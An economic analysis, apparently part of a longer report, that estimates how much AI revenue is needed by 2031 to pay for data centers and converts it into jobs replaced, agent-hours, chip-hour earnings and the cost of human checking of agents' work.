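If yearly capital spending is $1.5 trillion in 2031, the required revenue for that year is about $2.6 trillion by the loan formula if capacity is still expanding quickly, or $6 trillion by Bain's ratio. The lower target is 13 times the $200 billion that customers now spend on AI. Reaching it in five years requires growth of 13^(1/5) − 1, or 67% a year.

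| End-customer spending now | Yearly growth needed for $2.6 trillion | Yearly growth needed for $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77% | 109% |
| $200 billion | 67% | 97% |
| $300 billion | 54% | 82% |

The developers' revenue has grown much faster than this. OpenAI's rose around 250%, from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $197 million at the end of 2024 to $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and then twelvefold in the following year.

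Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and the dollar increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. In October, Blodget (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that the company had barely grown between July and September, and that most of the quarter's increase reflected growth before July. Later figures partly support this. A September run-rate of $71 billion and quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion imply that revenue grew about 5% a month within the quarter.

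Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on stronger competition and customers' dislike of some Claude models. Price cuts and contract discounts also took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, according to Nolan. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's 14% rise in the run-rate supports that view, although it is only one month.

Customers' spending must grow by 4.4% a month to rise from $200 billion to $2.6 trillion in five years, and by 5.8% a month to reach $6 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter pace of about 5% a month is between these two rates. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full, the developers' combined run-rate rose about 7% in October, from $141 billion to $151 billion, and all of the increase came from Anthropic.

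Short periods like these support very different forecasts. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's revenue next year would be about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continued, and $193 billion at the slowest of the growth rates it measured from the filing. The lower figure is almost the same as the October run-rate, so it implies almost no further growth.

Sustaining 67% annual growth also becomes harder as the amounts get larger, because AI customers would have to add about $134 billion of spending in the first year and more than $1 trillion in the fifth. If Anthropic instead kept adding $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue every quarter, it would have revenue of about $500 billion a year by late 2031. That would be more than Alphabet's sales in 2025, but less than a fifth of the low target.

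## Translating revenue into human work replaced

To reach the 2031 targets, AI companies need customers to spend far more than they do now. Customers who buy AI to do work they now pay people for will want it to cost less than those people. An analyst can use this to convert revenue into an amount of work:

jobs' worth of work = revenue ÷ (value capture rate × yearly cost of a worker)

Dividing revenue by the value capture rate, which is the share of customers' savings that goes to the seller, gives the customers' total savings. Dividing those savings by the annual cost of employing one worker, including benefits, gives the number of jobs' worth of work that AI replaces.

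Suppose AI companies need $2.5 trillion in annual revenue and a worker costs $100,000 a year. If AI companies receive everything their customers save on labor, AI has to do the work of 25 million jobs. If they receive a tenth of the savings, customers have to save $25 trillion, which is the cost of 250 million jobs. Ivezic (2026) published the same range in September, in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, and compared it with the number of American jobs.

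The low end could not happen in practice, because a customer who pays the seller every dollar saved has no reason to buy. Customers also pay to install the software and check its work. If AI does $100 of staff work but needs $20 of setup and checking, the seller can collect at most $80.

The $100,000 is close to the average pay and benefits for an American job. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). In an economy of about $31.8 trillion, that is $15.8 trillion, or roughly $99,000 for each of the 159 million jobs.

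### Comparing with the world's wages

AI companies sell worldwide, so comparing their required revenue with American jobs alone makes the task look harder than it is. World labor income is a fairer comparison. The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* gives labor's share of world GDP as 52.6% in 2025 and the number of workers as 3.6 billion. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* puts world GDP at $123.6 trillion, using International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections. Together, these figures imply labor income of about $65 trillion a year, or $18,000 per worker.

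The table applies the formula to $2.5 trillion of revenue.

| Value capture rate | Savings customers need | Jobs' worth at $100,000 | Jobs' worth at $18,000 | Share of world labor income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.5 trillion | 25 million | 140 million | 4% |
| 50% | $5 trillion | 50 million | 280 million | 8% |
| 25% | $10 trillion | 100 million | 550 million | 15% |
| 10% | $25 trillion | 250 million | 1.4 billion | 38% |

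The last column is the most useful because it doesn't require guessing which workers the AI replaces. Replacing one American programmer can save as much money as replacing several Indian clerks, so the same savings can mean very different job counts. For Bain's $6 trillion, the share of world labor income would be 37% at a 25% capture rate and 92% at 10%.

The $65 trillion probably overstates the market. According to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), the measure includes the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work. A farmer who works for herself has no payroll to cut, so AI sellers would find it hard to capture that income. The UN also appears to weight countries by what their money buys locally, which gives poor countries more influence on the 52.6% than their dollar incomes would.

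A mixed case is more realistic than either job column. Suppose Americans pay 40% of the $2.5 trillion, workers elsewhere who compete with AI cost $50,000 each, and the capture rate is 25%. AI would then do the work of 40 million jobs in the United States, a quarter of all jobs there, and 120 million jobs abroad.

### Hours saved and output added

A job's worth of work can be made up of small parts of many people's jobs. Replacing 100 million jobs' worth could mean 100 million people out of work, or AI doing a tenth of the current work of a billion people. In the second case, employers save money only if they reorganize, for example by having nine people do what remains of ten people's work.

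Small time savings often don't reduce an employer's labor costs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and linked their answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no detectable effect on pay or hours. An employer benefits when staff finish their work 15 minutes early each day, but this doesn't free up money to pay for AI.

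The customer can also use the gain to produce more. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at one company and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. The formula gives the same result for a company with a fixed number of calls, which could manage with 13% fewer hours, and for one with a long queue, which could keep everyone and answer more calls.

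Some AI revenue replaces no human work. When an advertiser moves its budget from a search engine to a chatbot, for example, the money only shifts between technology companies. If 40% of the $2.5 trillion came from advertising, entertainment and products that nobody made before, only $1.5 trillion would depend on doing existing work. At a 25% capture rate and $100,000 a worker, the estimate would fall from 100 million jobs' worth of work to 60 million. An analyst should therefore exclude revenue that replaces no work before converting the rest into jobs, and call the result "work done by AI" instead of "jobs lost".

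### What sets the value capture rate

The customer's next best option, often another AI model, limits what a seller can charge. Suppose the best model saves a law firm $80 on each contract it reviews, after the cost of checking. A rival model that anyone can download saves $70 and costs $5 to run, leaving the firm $65 better off. The best model's developer can therefore charge at most $15 per contract, a capture rate of 19% of the $80 saving.

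If the downloadable model were worse and saved only $40, the firm would be $35 better off with it. The leading developer could then charge up to $45, or 56% of the savings. Its capture rate depends mostly on its lead over rivals and only partly on how useful its model is.

That lead is currently short. Open-weight models are trained models that their developers publish for others to run. Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. A three-month lead still matters to customers who need the newest abilities, but it gives the seller little pricing power for jobs that last quarter's models already did well.

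Cheap closed models add to the pressure. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of general ability. The smaller Muse Ember scored 36 and cost about a fiftieth as much per task (November 2026, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*). A customer with simple work has little reason to pay about fifty times as much for eight more points.

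Competition lowers prices only if customers can switch, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave or cut back with little or no notice. Switching gets harder once a company has connected a model to its own files and software, tested it on its own cases and trained staff to use it. Developers that sell finished products, such as coding tools, do so partly to make switching harder. Rivals also can't take on every customer who wants to leave while computing capacity is short, which supports prices for now.

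Actual capture rates are hard to observe because customers rarely publish what they save, but subscriptions allow a rough estimate. *The Economics of AI Scale*, by the investment manager PIMCO, assumes that each user brings in $20 a month, or $240 a year. If the subscription saves a $100,000 worker 3% of their time, as the Danish users reported, the saving is $3,000 and the capture rate is 8%. The rate would be lower with today's more capable models at the same price, and higher for customers who pay by usage.

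*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001. That figure measures their extra profit, so it is far too low to use as the value capture rate in the formula. It does show how quickly competition usually passes gains on to buyers, which is a reason for caution about assuming a high rate. For AI, a 25% capture rate is a reasonable middle assumption, with 10% and 50% as tests.

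Lower prices bring in more customers, but they also mean AI must do more work to earn each dollar. A million dollars of revenue represents about 53 jobs' worth of work at $15 a contract and 107 at $7.50. The margin on each contract falls faster than the price. If a contract costs the developer $5 to run, halving the price cuts the margin from $10 to $2.50, so the developer needs four times as many contracts to earn the same amount toward its capital costs. Price cuts can still increase profit if running costs also fall or if customers use far more AI.

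### Where Bain expects the money to come from

Bain's yearly target of $6 trillion is the highest of the published estimates, and Bain has listed where the money might come from in 2031. Dina reports the amounts below, except for the remainder, which is $6 trillion minus the other amounts.

| Source | Revenue a year by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $200–400 billion |
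| Enterprise products for software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT | $1–1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots with advertising that replace much of web search | $100–200 billion or more |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $400 billion |
| Robots, simulations and digital twins (computer models of real objects) | $900 billion |
| Products that do not exist yet | About $2.7–3.4 trillion |

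About half of the total comes from the last row, for which Bain's examples include drug discovery, mental health support and new materials for batteries and chips. The other rows add up to $2.6–3.3 trillion, enough to meet the lower 2031 target of $2.6 trillion if all of that revenue materializes. Bain's higher target therefore depends on inventions that nobody can price, not only on markets that analysts can examine.

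The enterprise row covers the uses of AI that most directly replace or assist paid work. At a 25% capture rate, $1–1.4 trillion of revenue requires $4–5.6 trillion of savings or gains, equivalent to 40–56 million jobs at $100,000 each in a handful of office occupations. Even this part of Bain's list, which looks the most familiar, would require a very large change in how companies do this work.

The $900 billion for robots and simulations assumes a 10% cut in research and manufacturing costs. If $900 billion is the whole saving, those costs total $9 trillion, and AI sellers would have to capture all of the saving to earn $900 billion. At a 25% capture rate, they would earn $225 billion. The search row may also overstate new revenue, because a chatbot that takes advertising from Google's own search pages adds nothing to Google's sales unless advertisers pay more than before.

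Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue’s Gonna Come From* compares the $6 trillion with Gartner's forecast of just under $6.4 trillion in worldwide IT spending in 2026, including devices, software and services. To reach $6 trillion, AI companies need money that is now spent on things other than IT, or money that does not exist yet, because a bigger share of IT budgets would not be enough.

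David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, calls today's debate "fixated on employee productivity" and says that funding the infrastructure would require adding about 1% to yearly world growth. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.4% for 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If growth ran at 4.4% instead for five years, world output in 2031 would be about $7 trillion higher. AI revenue of $6 trillion would equal more than four-fifths of that gain, leaving AI's customers very little of it. Either growth would have to rise by more than one percentage point, or a large part of the $6 trillion would have to replace existing spending, including wages.

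### What the labor market has shown so far

The formula also works on today's revenue. At a 25% capture rate and $100,000 a worker, the roughly $200 billion that customers spend on AI corresponds to 8 million jobs' worth of work. If Americans account for 40% of the spending, 3.2 million of those jobs are in the United States, or 2% of all jobs there.

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, about one-fifteenth of the 3.2 million, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The count misses workers whom companies never hired, and it may include cuts that managers would have made anyway but blamed on AI. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data center construction has added 319,000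 jobs beyond the earlier trend, though most will last only until construction ends.

Unemployment shows a similar pattern. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The International Labour Organization (ILO) projected a stable worldwide rate of about 4.9% for 2026, or 186 million people (Lennon, 2026). Low unemployment is consistent with AI mostly assisting workers, but also with replaced workers quickly finding other, perhaps worse, jobs. The rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

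Productivity should rise in either case. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*) reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI had saved 2% of all American work within two years, it would have supplied about one percentage point of that growth each year, and growth from all other sources would have been unusually weak. More likely, much of the AI that customers buy hasn't raised measured output yet, because they are experimenting, using it for personal tasks or still reorganizing.

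Labor's share of income is falling, as it would if AI replaced workers on a large scale. American employees received 49.6% of income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the decline started long before AI agents. The ILO found that workers' income grew by 53% over two decades while productivity grew by 58% (UN News, *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth*, 2024). Labor's worldwide share fell from 53.0% to 52.6% between 2015 and 2025. Separating AI's effect from that trend requires data on particular companies and occupations.

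In the widest company survey, *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Yotzov and colleagues questioned almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Both changes are small compared with the 15% of world labor income that the target requires. However, the survey predates most of 2026's gains in AI agents, and executives may forecast their own companies poorly.

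Payroll records show a sharper effect on young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP and reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed workers since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and largely absent where they use it to assist their own work. The researchers tried to rule out two other explanations, higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic, by comparing workers within the same company. If they are right, companies have begun replacing workers by hiring fewer of them, which layoff counts don't capture.

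### Replacement, assistance or slow adoption

Some argue that AI companies have to replace workers on a large scale, because no other source of revenue is big enough to pay for the data centers. Market sizes support this argument, since $2.5 trillion is 39% of world IT spending but only 4% of world labor income. Bain & Company's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) describes operating spending already shifting from headcount to tokens, the units of text that AI developers charge for. Replacing workers also produces savings that customers can see in their accounts, so it is easier to charge for than saving an employee fifteen minutes.

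PIMCO uses similar arithmetic to argue that labor savings are not enough and that much of AI's value will have to come from new ideas and products. Its example has 4.9 billion people or software agents each bringing in $20 a month, or $1.2 trillion a year in total. If all of that came from labor savings, workers' share of US income would have to fall by 4 percentage points. It fell by 5 points from 2000 to 2010, when American companies moved much of their manufacturing abroad.

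Two of PIMCO's assumptions bias its estimate of the fall in labor's share of income, in opposite directions. It compares AI revenue from users around the world with American incomes alone, which overstates the fall. Measured against world GDP, $1.2 trillion is only 1 point. It also assumes that AI sellers keep all the savings, which understates the fall. If they kept 25%, the worldwide fall would be 4 points. At the same rate, $2.5 trillion would lower labor's worldwide share by 8 points, 20 times the decline of the past decade. PIMCO's conclusion still holds after both corrections, because governments and workers would not easily accept a shift that large within a few years.

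Bain reached the same view by looking at savings. In 2025 it calculated that even with AI-related savings, investors would be $800 billion short of the $2 trillion a year they needed by 2030. Bain's chapter *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn 2026) argues that AI has to open new sources of growth. But new products are the least predictable source of revenue on Bain's list, and the easiest to add to a forecast to make it reach the required total.

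Assisting workers could also bring in large sums if the gains were big and widespread. A 3% saving for every worker on Earth would be worth almost $2 trillion a year, and AI sellers would receive about $490 billion if they captured 25% of it. For them to receive $2.5 trillion at that rate, the saving would have to be 15% in every occupation, including farming and construction. That is similar to the gain among the customer support agents, whose work is well suited to AI. Assistance alone therefore looks too small to meet the 2031 targets unless AI improves most jobs by about that much.

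Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus more on timing. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. That fits sales so far, which software development leads, because programmers can run tests on the code AI writes. An accountant or a hospital manager often cannot check a result without redoing much of the work, and unsupervised agents still fail often enough that their work needs checking.

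Bain agrees that productivity and growth depend on how fast organizations absorb AI. Both views allow for large-scale replacement of human work, but later. The delay matters because the chips last about six years. If a company needs eight years to reorganize around AI, its spending will come too late for the owners building data centers now and will go to the next generation instead.

The best evidence against slow adoption is Anthropic's quarterly revenue, which rose twelvefold in a year. But that growth came largely from businesses that pay by usage, many of them presumably the quickest to adopt, and the average company in the executives' survey had barely changed. In 2031, AI revenue could plausibly reach the lower target through replacement in a few office occupations, assistance in many others and some new products. Reaching $6 trillion would take faster adoption than companies have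 yet managed, or the unknown products in Bain's last row. Kurtenbach quotes IMF head Kristalina Georgieva's estimate that AI will over time affect around 40% of the world's jobs, "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated," so only part of that 40% would count as work replaced.

### Whether replaced workers can still buy

When AI replaces work on this scale, the money saved on wages goes to other people. If customers save $10 trillion in wages and pay AI companies $2.5 trillion, they keep the other $7.5 trillion as profit or, if competition forces them to, pass it on through lower prices. The $2.5 trillion goes to the AI companies' suppliers, staff and investors. A common objection is that replacement would defeat itself, because people who lose their wages buy less and the businesses that sell to them then have less money for AI. In its simplest form, this objection is mistaken because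 it leaves out the money that others gain.

The objection is stronger when it concerns who gets the money. Suppose workers spend 95 cents of each dollar they earn and shareholders spend 50 cents of each extra dollar they receive. If all $10 trillion moved from workers to shareholders, spending would fall by $4.5 trillion a year, nearly 4% of world GDP, unless companies invested more or governments stepped in with tax cuts, benefits or lower interest rates. If competition instead made companies pass the $7.5 trillion on to buyers through lower prices, everyone who still had an income could buy more, and spending would fall by much less.

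A higher capture rate therefore lets AI companies earn their revenue by replacing far fewer workers, but it sends more of the savings to investors, who spend less of what they receive, and leaves less to reach households through lower prices. The speed of the change matters at any capture rate, because a worker who loses a job this year loses the income right away, while prices might take five years to fall. The drop in household spending would first hurt businesses that sell to households, and with them the consumer subscriptions and advertising in Bain's table.

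Replaced workers may also push wages down by competing for the remaining jobs. Replacing the next worker would then save less, and AI sellers would have to charge less. At a 25% capture rate, a fall in wages from $100,000 to $80,000 a worker would raise the amount of work AI must replace to earn $2.5 trillion from 100 million jobs' worth to 125 million.

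## Translating revenue into AI agents at work

An analyst can also start from the data centers and calculate how many AI agents their chips would have to run to earn the required revenue. This approach depends more on what a chip must earn per hour and what customers will pay for an hour of an agent's time, and less on wages.

### What each chip must earn

Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus holds about 5,850 racks of 72 chips, or roughly 420,000 chips, which gives the owner about 3.7 billion chip-hours to sell each year. To bring in $16 billion a year, the owner must charge about $4.30 per chip-hour if it sells every hour, or $7.20 if it sells 60% of them. An owner that only rents out machines needs about $2.50 per chip-hour if it sells every hour, or a little over $4 if it sells 60%.

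*Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (Kingsley, 2026) also arrives at about 60%, in a model of a one-megawatt installation that answers customers' requests. In the model, the chips sit idle 15% of the time, and the operator keeps 12% of the rest free for bursts of demand. Small batches, maintenance, slow responses and rejected answers each take another 3–8%. These losses compound, and what remains is the share of theoretical output the operator can sell. Kingsley assumed these percentages instead of measuring them, but 60% is a reasonable figure for planning. Pooling eight customers whose demand is only partly correlated raises the modeled share to 67%, which would lower the campus's target to about $6.40 an hour.

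Current rental prices mostly exceed what a landlord needs. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, an analysis by Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses $3 per chip-hour as a conservative rate. It also reports that large blocks of capacity available within months cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, or about $12.50 per chip-hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median on-demand price for the newest chips at $5.45 in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. That group mixes several models, including a consumer graphics card, so it is only a rough match for the campus's chips.

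But rents fall as chips age, and the owner must average its target over six years. Sarı's median rent for chips released between 2020 and 2023 is $1.60, although those chips also cost less to buy.

### What developers earn per chip-hour

Developers rent most of their chips, so an analyst can estimate their revenue per chip-hour by dividing revenue by computing costs and multiplying by the average rent per chip-hour. This doesn't require knowing how many chips they have. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of computing costs. If it paid an average of $3 per chip-hour, its revenue was about $5.20 per chip-hour.

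OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It earned 80 cents in revenue per dollar of that spending, or $2.40 per chip-hour at the same rent of $3. The ratio has probably changed little since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or about 80 cents per dollar of that average.

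These figures should be compared with $4.30, not $7.20, because developers pay for rented chips whether or not they are busy. At a $3 rent, Anthropic earns more than the target and OpenAI earns a little over half of it.

A more common method divides revenue by electrical power. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* gives $21.4 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and $12.6 billion for OpenAI, but it divides run-rates from April 2026 by capacity from the end of 2025. If Anthropic's capacity had grown 30% by April, its figure would fall to about $16.5 billion. The capacity figures also probably count only the power that reaches the computing equipment. On that basis, the campus's $16 billion target becomes about $19 billion per gigawatt.

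Some estimates are much higher, but they cover only the chips that are serving paying customers. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion per gigawatt a year, or at least $25 per chip-hour, by selling access to their models at list prices. Their estimate comes from a simulation of chips running coding tasks, and it leaves out discounts, free users and research. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who puts Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt.

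Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. If Anthropic's split were the same in 2026, the chips serving its customers would earn about $10 an hour, and the research chips would earn nothing. The data center owner has to recover the cost of both, so the average across all chips is the right figure to compare with the target.

Developers' earnings are also a poor guide to the rest of the industry. At the end of 2025, the five developers that Epoch AI tracks used computing equal to about 6.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents. If customers' roughly $200 billion of yearly AI spending were spread over those 13 million, each H100-equivalent would earn about $1.75 an hour. The campus's chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s on paper, need to earn $1.70 an hour per H100-equivalent.

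The apparent match pairs the $200 billion from late 2026 with a chip count from a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, the stock of computing power has more than doubled since the end of 2025, so the industry average is now probably below 90 cents, about half the target.

### From revenue to agent-hours

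The number of agent-hours customers must buy is the required revenue divided by the price of an agent-hour, meaning one hour of one agent running. At an assumed price of $5, revenue of $1 trillion a year requires 200 billion agent-hours. That equals the yearly hours of 100 million full-time workers at 2,000 hours each, or of about 23 million agents running around the clock.

| Price per agent-hour | Agent-hours for $1 trillion | Full-time workers with the same hours | Agents running around the clock |
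|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 trillion | 500 million | 114 million |
| $5 | 200 billion | 100 million | 23 million |
| $20 | 50 billion | 25 million | 5.7 million |
| $40 | 25 billion | 12.5 million | 2.9 million |

If all of the $2.6 trillion required in 2031 came from agents priced at $5 an hour, customers would need to run about 59 million of them around the clock. As with the job estimates, an analyst should first subtract revenue that involves no agent, such as advertising.

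The result agrees with the earlier job calculation. A worker who costs $100,000 a year costs $50 an hour, so an agent that replaces an hour of work for $5 has a value capture rate of 10%. At that rate, earning $1 trillion in revenue also requires agents to do 100 million jobs' worth of work.

The $5 has some support. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 could do a programming task that takes a person an hour for $1–10, compared with $50–100 for a programmer. But that price is for an hour of human work, which the agent may finish much sooner. If an agent needs 15 minutes for the task, the $1 trillion supports 5.7 million agents running around the clock instead of 23 million, with the same total amount of work done.

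Heavy use now costs far more per running hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 agent-hours. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940 a day, or about $38 per agent-hour.

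OpenAI's researchers do unusually hard work with the most expensive models, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices. Even so, $5 an hour may be much too low for the most demanding work. At $38 an hour, an agent is worth buying only if it works faster than a person or replaces an expensive one. At that price, about 3 million agents would be enough to earn $1 trillion.

### Whether the chips could run that many agents

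At $5 an agent-hour, a campus chip that must earn $7.20 for each hour it is in use has to run about 1.4 agents at once. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate suggests that this is feasible. It compares the text a model can produce with the text a person gets through in a day, in three steps:

1. OpenAI had computing equal to about 480,000 H100s for serving customers. From that figure and from ChatGPT's message counts, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day.
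2. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make 19 trillion tokens equal to 80 million workers. On programming tasks, though, GPT-5 used 0.8–8 million tokens to match a person's eight-hour day, which gives only 2.4–24 million workers.
3. Combining the two methods gives about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

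The estimate covers only tasks that the model could already do. Methods that compare computing power with the human brain's give about 100,000 workers for the same chips, so the choice of method matters more than any single input. Milkweed calculates in *Compute as People* that existing chips could replace about 1% of the world's knowledge workers even if AI could do every office task. If there are a billion such workers, that is about 10 million.

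Epoch AI's middle estimate works out to nearly five hours of human work per H100-hour. Its calculation includes a utilization rate of 5–30%, which is the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed that a model uses. Dividing $4.30 by 15% to get a target of $29 an hour would be a mistake, because a chip running at 15% of its arithmetic speed can still be sold for every hour of the day.

The same ratio can test the Columbia model's 188 gigawatts, which would power about 79 million chips. If half of them serve customers and each does only as much as an H100, they could do the yearly work of about 840 million people. At $5 an hour, earning the model's required revenue of $3.55 trillion would take the work of 355 million people. But at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the chips could do the work of only about 48 million people, and customers would have to pay much more per hour to produce the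 same revenue.

Newer hardware and software should raise the number of agents per chip. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at Microsoft, sorting one peak hour of customers' requests by length, so that long ones no longer delayed short ones, cut the number of chips needed by about half.

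Running twice as many agents on a chip doubles its revenue if the price of an agent-hour stays the same. If competition halves that price, the chip earns the same as before, and customers must find work for twice as many agents. For now, scarce compute may keep prices up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage that would first affect agents on long tasks, because they use the most memory.

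### What human checking costs

Customers also pay people to check what agents do, and that money doesn't go to AI companies. The gain from giving an agent a task is:

gain = p × V − C − R − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, V is the value of the finished task, C is the computing cost, R is the cost of checking, and F is the cost of a failure that nobody catches. Suppose a task is worth $50, computing costs $5, and a $50-an-hour employee spends 12 minutes checking the work, which costs $10. If the check catches every failure, F is zero for checked work.

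| Chance of success | Gain with checking | Gain without checking, failure costs $30 | Gain without checking, failure costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $25.00 | $29.00 | −$165.00 |
| 95% | $32.50 | $41.00 | −$7.50 |
| 99% | $34.50 | $44.20 | $34.50 |

Checking an agent's work is worthwhile when the chance of failure times the cost of a failure, (1 − p) × F, is more than the cost of the check, R. A $10 check is worthwhile if a failure costs more than $50 when the agent succeeds 80% of the time, more than $200 at 95%, and more than $1,000 at 99%. As agents improve, a company can therefore stop checking first drafts of internal memos long before it can stop checking payments to suppliers. Better agents make checking less worthwhile, but they also encourage companies to hand over work in which mistakes cost more.

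A company may also check too little because others bear part of the loss. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time and a failure costs $500, of which the company pays $100 and its customers $400. The expected loss is $25 per task, which is more than the $10 cost of a check. But the company's own share is only $5, so it saves money by not checking. Liability rules or contracts that made the company pay the full $500 would give it a reason to check.

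Suppose customers pay $1 trillion for 200 billion agent-hours. Reviewing 1% of those hours, at one hour of review each, takes 2 billion hours, or about a million full-time people. At $100,000 each, the reviewers cost $100 billion, a tenth of what customers pay for the agents. Checking every agent-hour for 12 minutes takes 20 million people and costs $2 trillion, twice the price of the agents.

Checking also makes price cuts less effective at winning new business. In the example, a customer who checks everything spends $15 an hour, and halving the agent's price lowers that only to $12.50. The number of people able to check also limits how many agents a firm can use. One reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each agent-hour can supervise the equivalent of five full-time agents. A firm with 100 accountants that wanted the work of 10,000 agents would need 2,000 reviewers, and few people other than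 accountants could do the job.

With a 1% sample, the same firm could manage with its 100 accountants. Random sampling shows how often the agents fail and takes little labor, but 99% of the failures still get through. It suits work where failures do little harm or are easy to undo. Tasks where a failure would be serious need a check every time.

Automatic checks, such as the tests programmers run on code, are cheaper but miss many problems. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often worked but wasn't ready to use because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Newer agents are better than the early-2025 ones in the study, but a test can still catch only the problems its author thought of.

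### How well agents work alone

The most direct test of unsupervised agents is the Remote Labor Index, created by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. Together, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and does the whole project alone. Human judges then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, judged by what a paying client would accept.

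When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, while the other models in its comparison scored 18–21%.

The rise came partly from better models and partly from how the agents were run. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. It also allowed each project up to 24 hours and $50 of computing ($150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more). A customer who gives an agent less time and money should expect a lower score.

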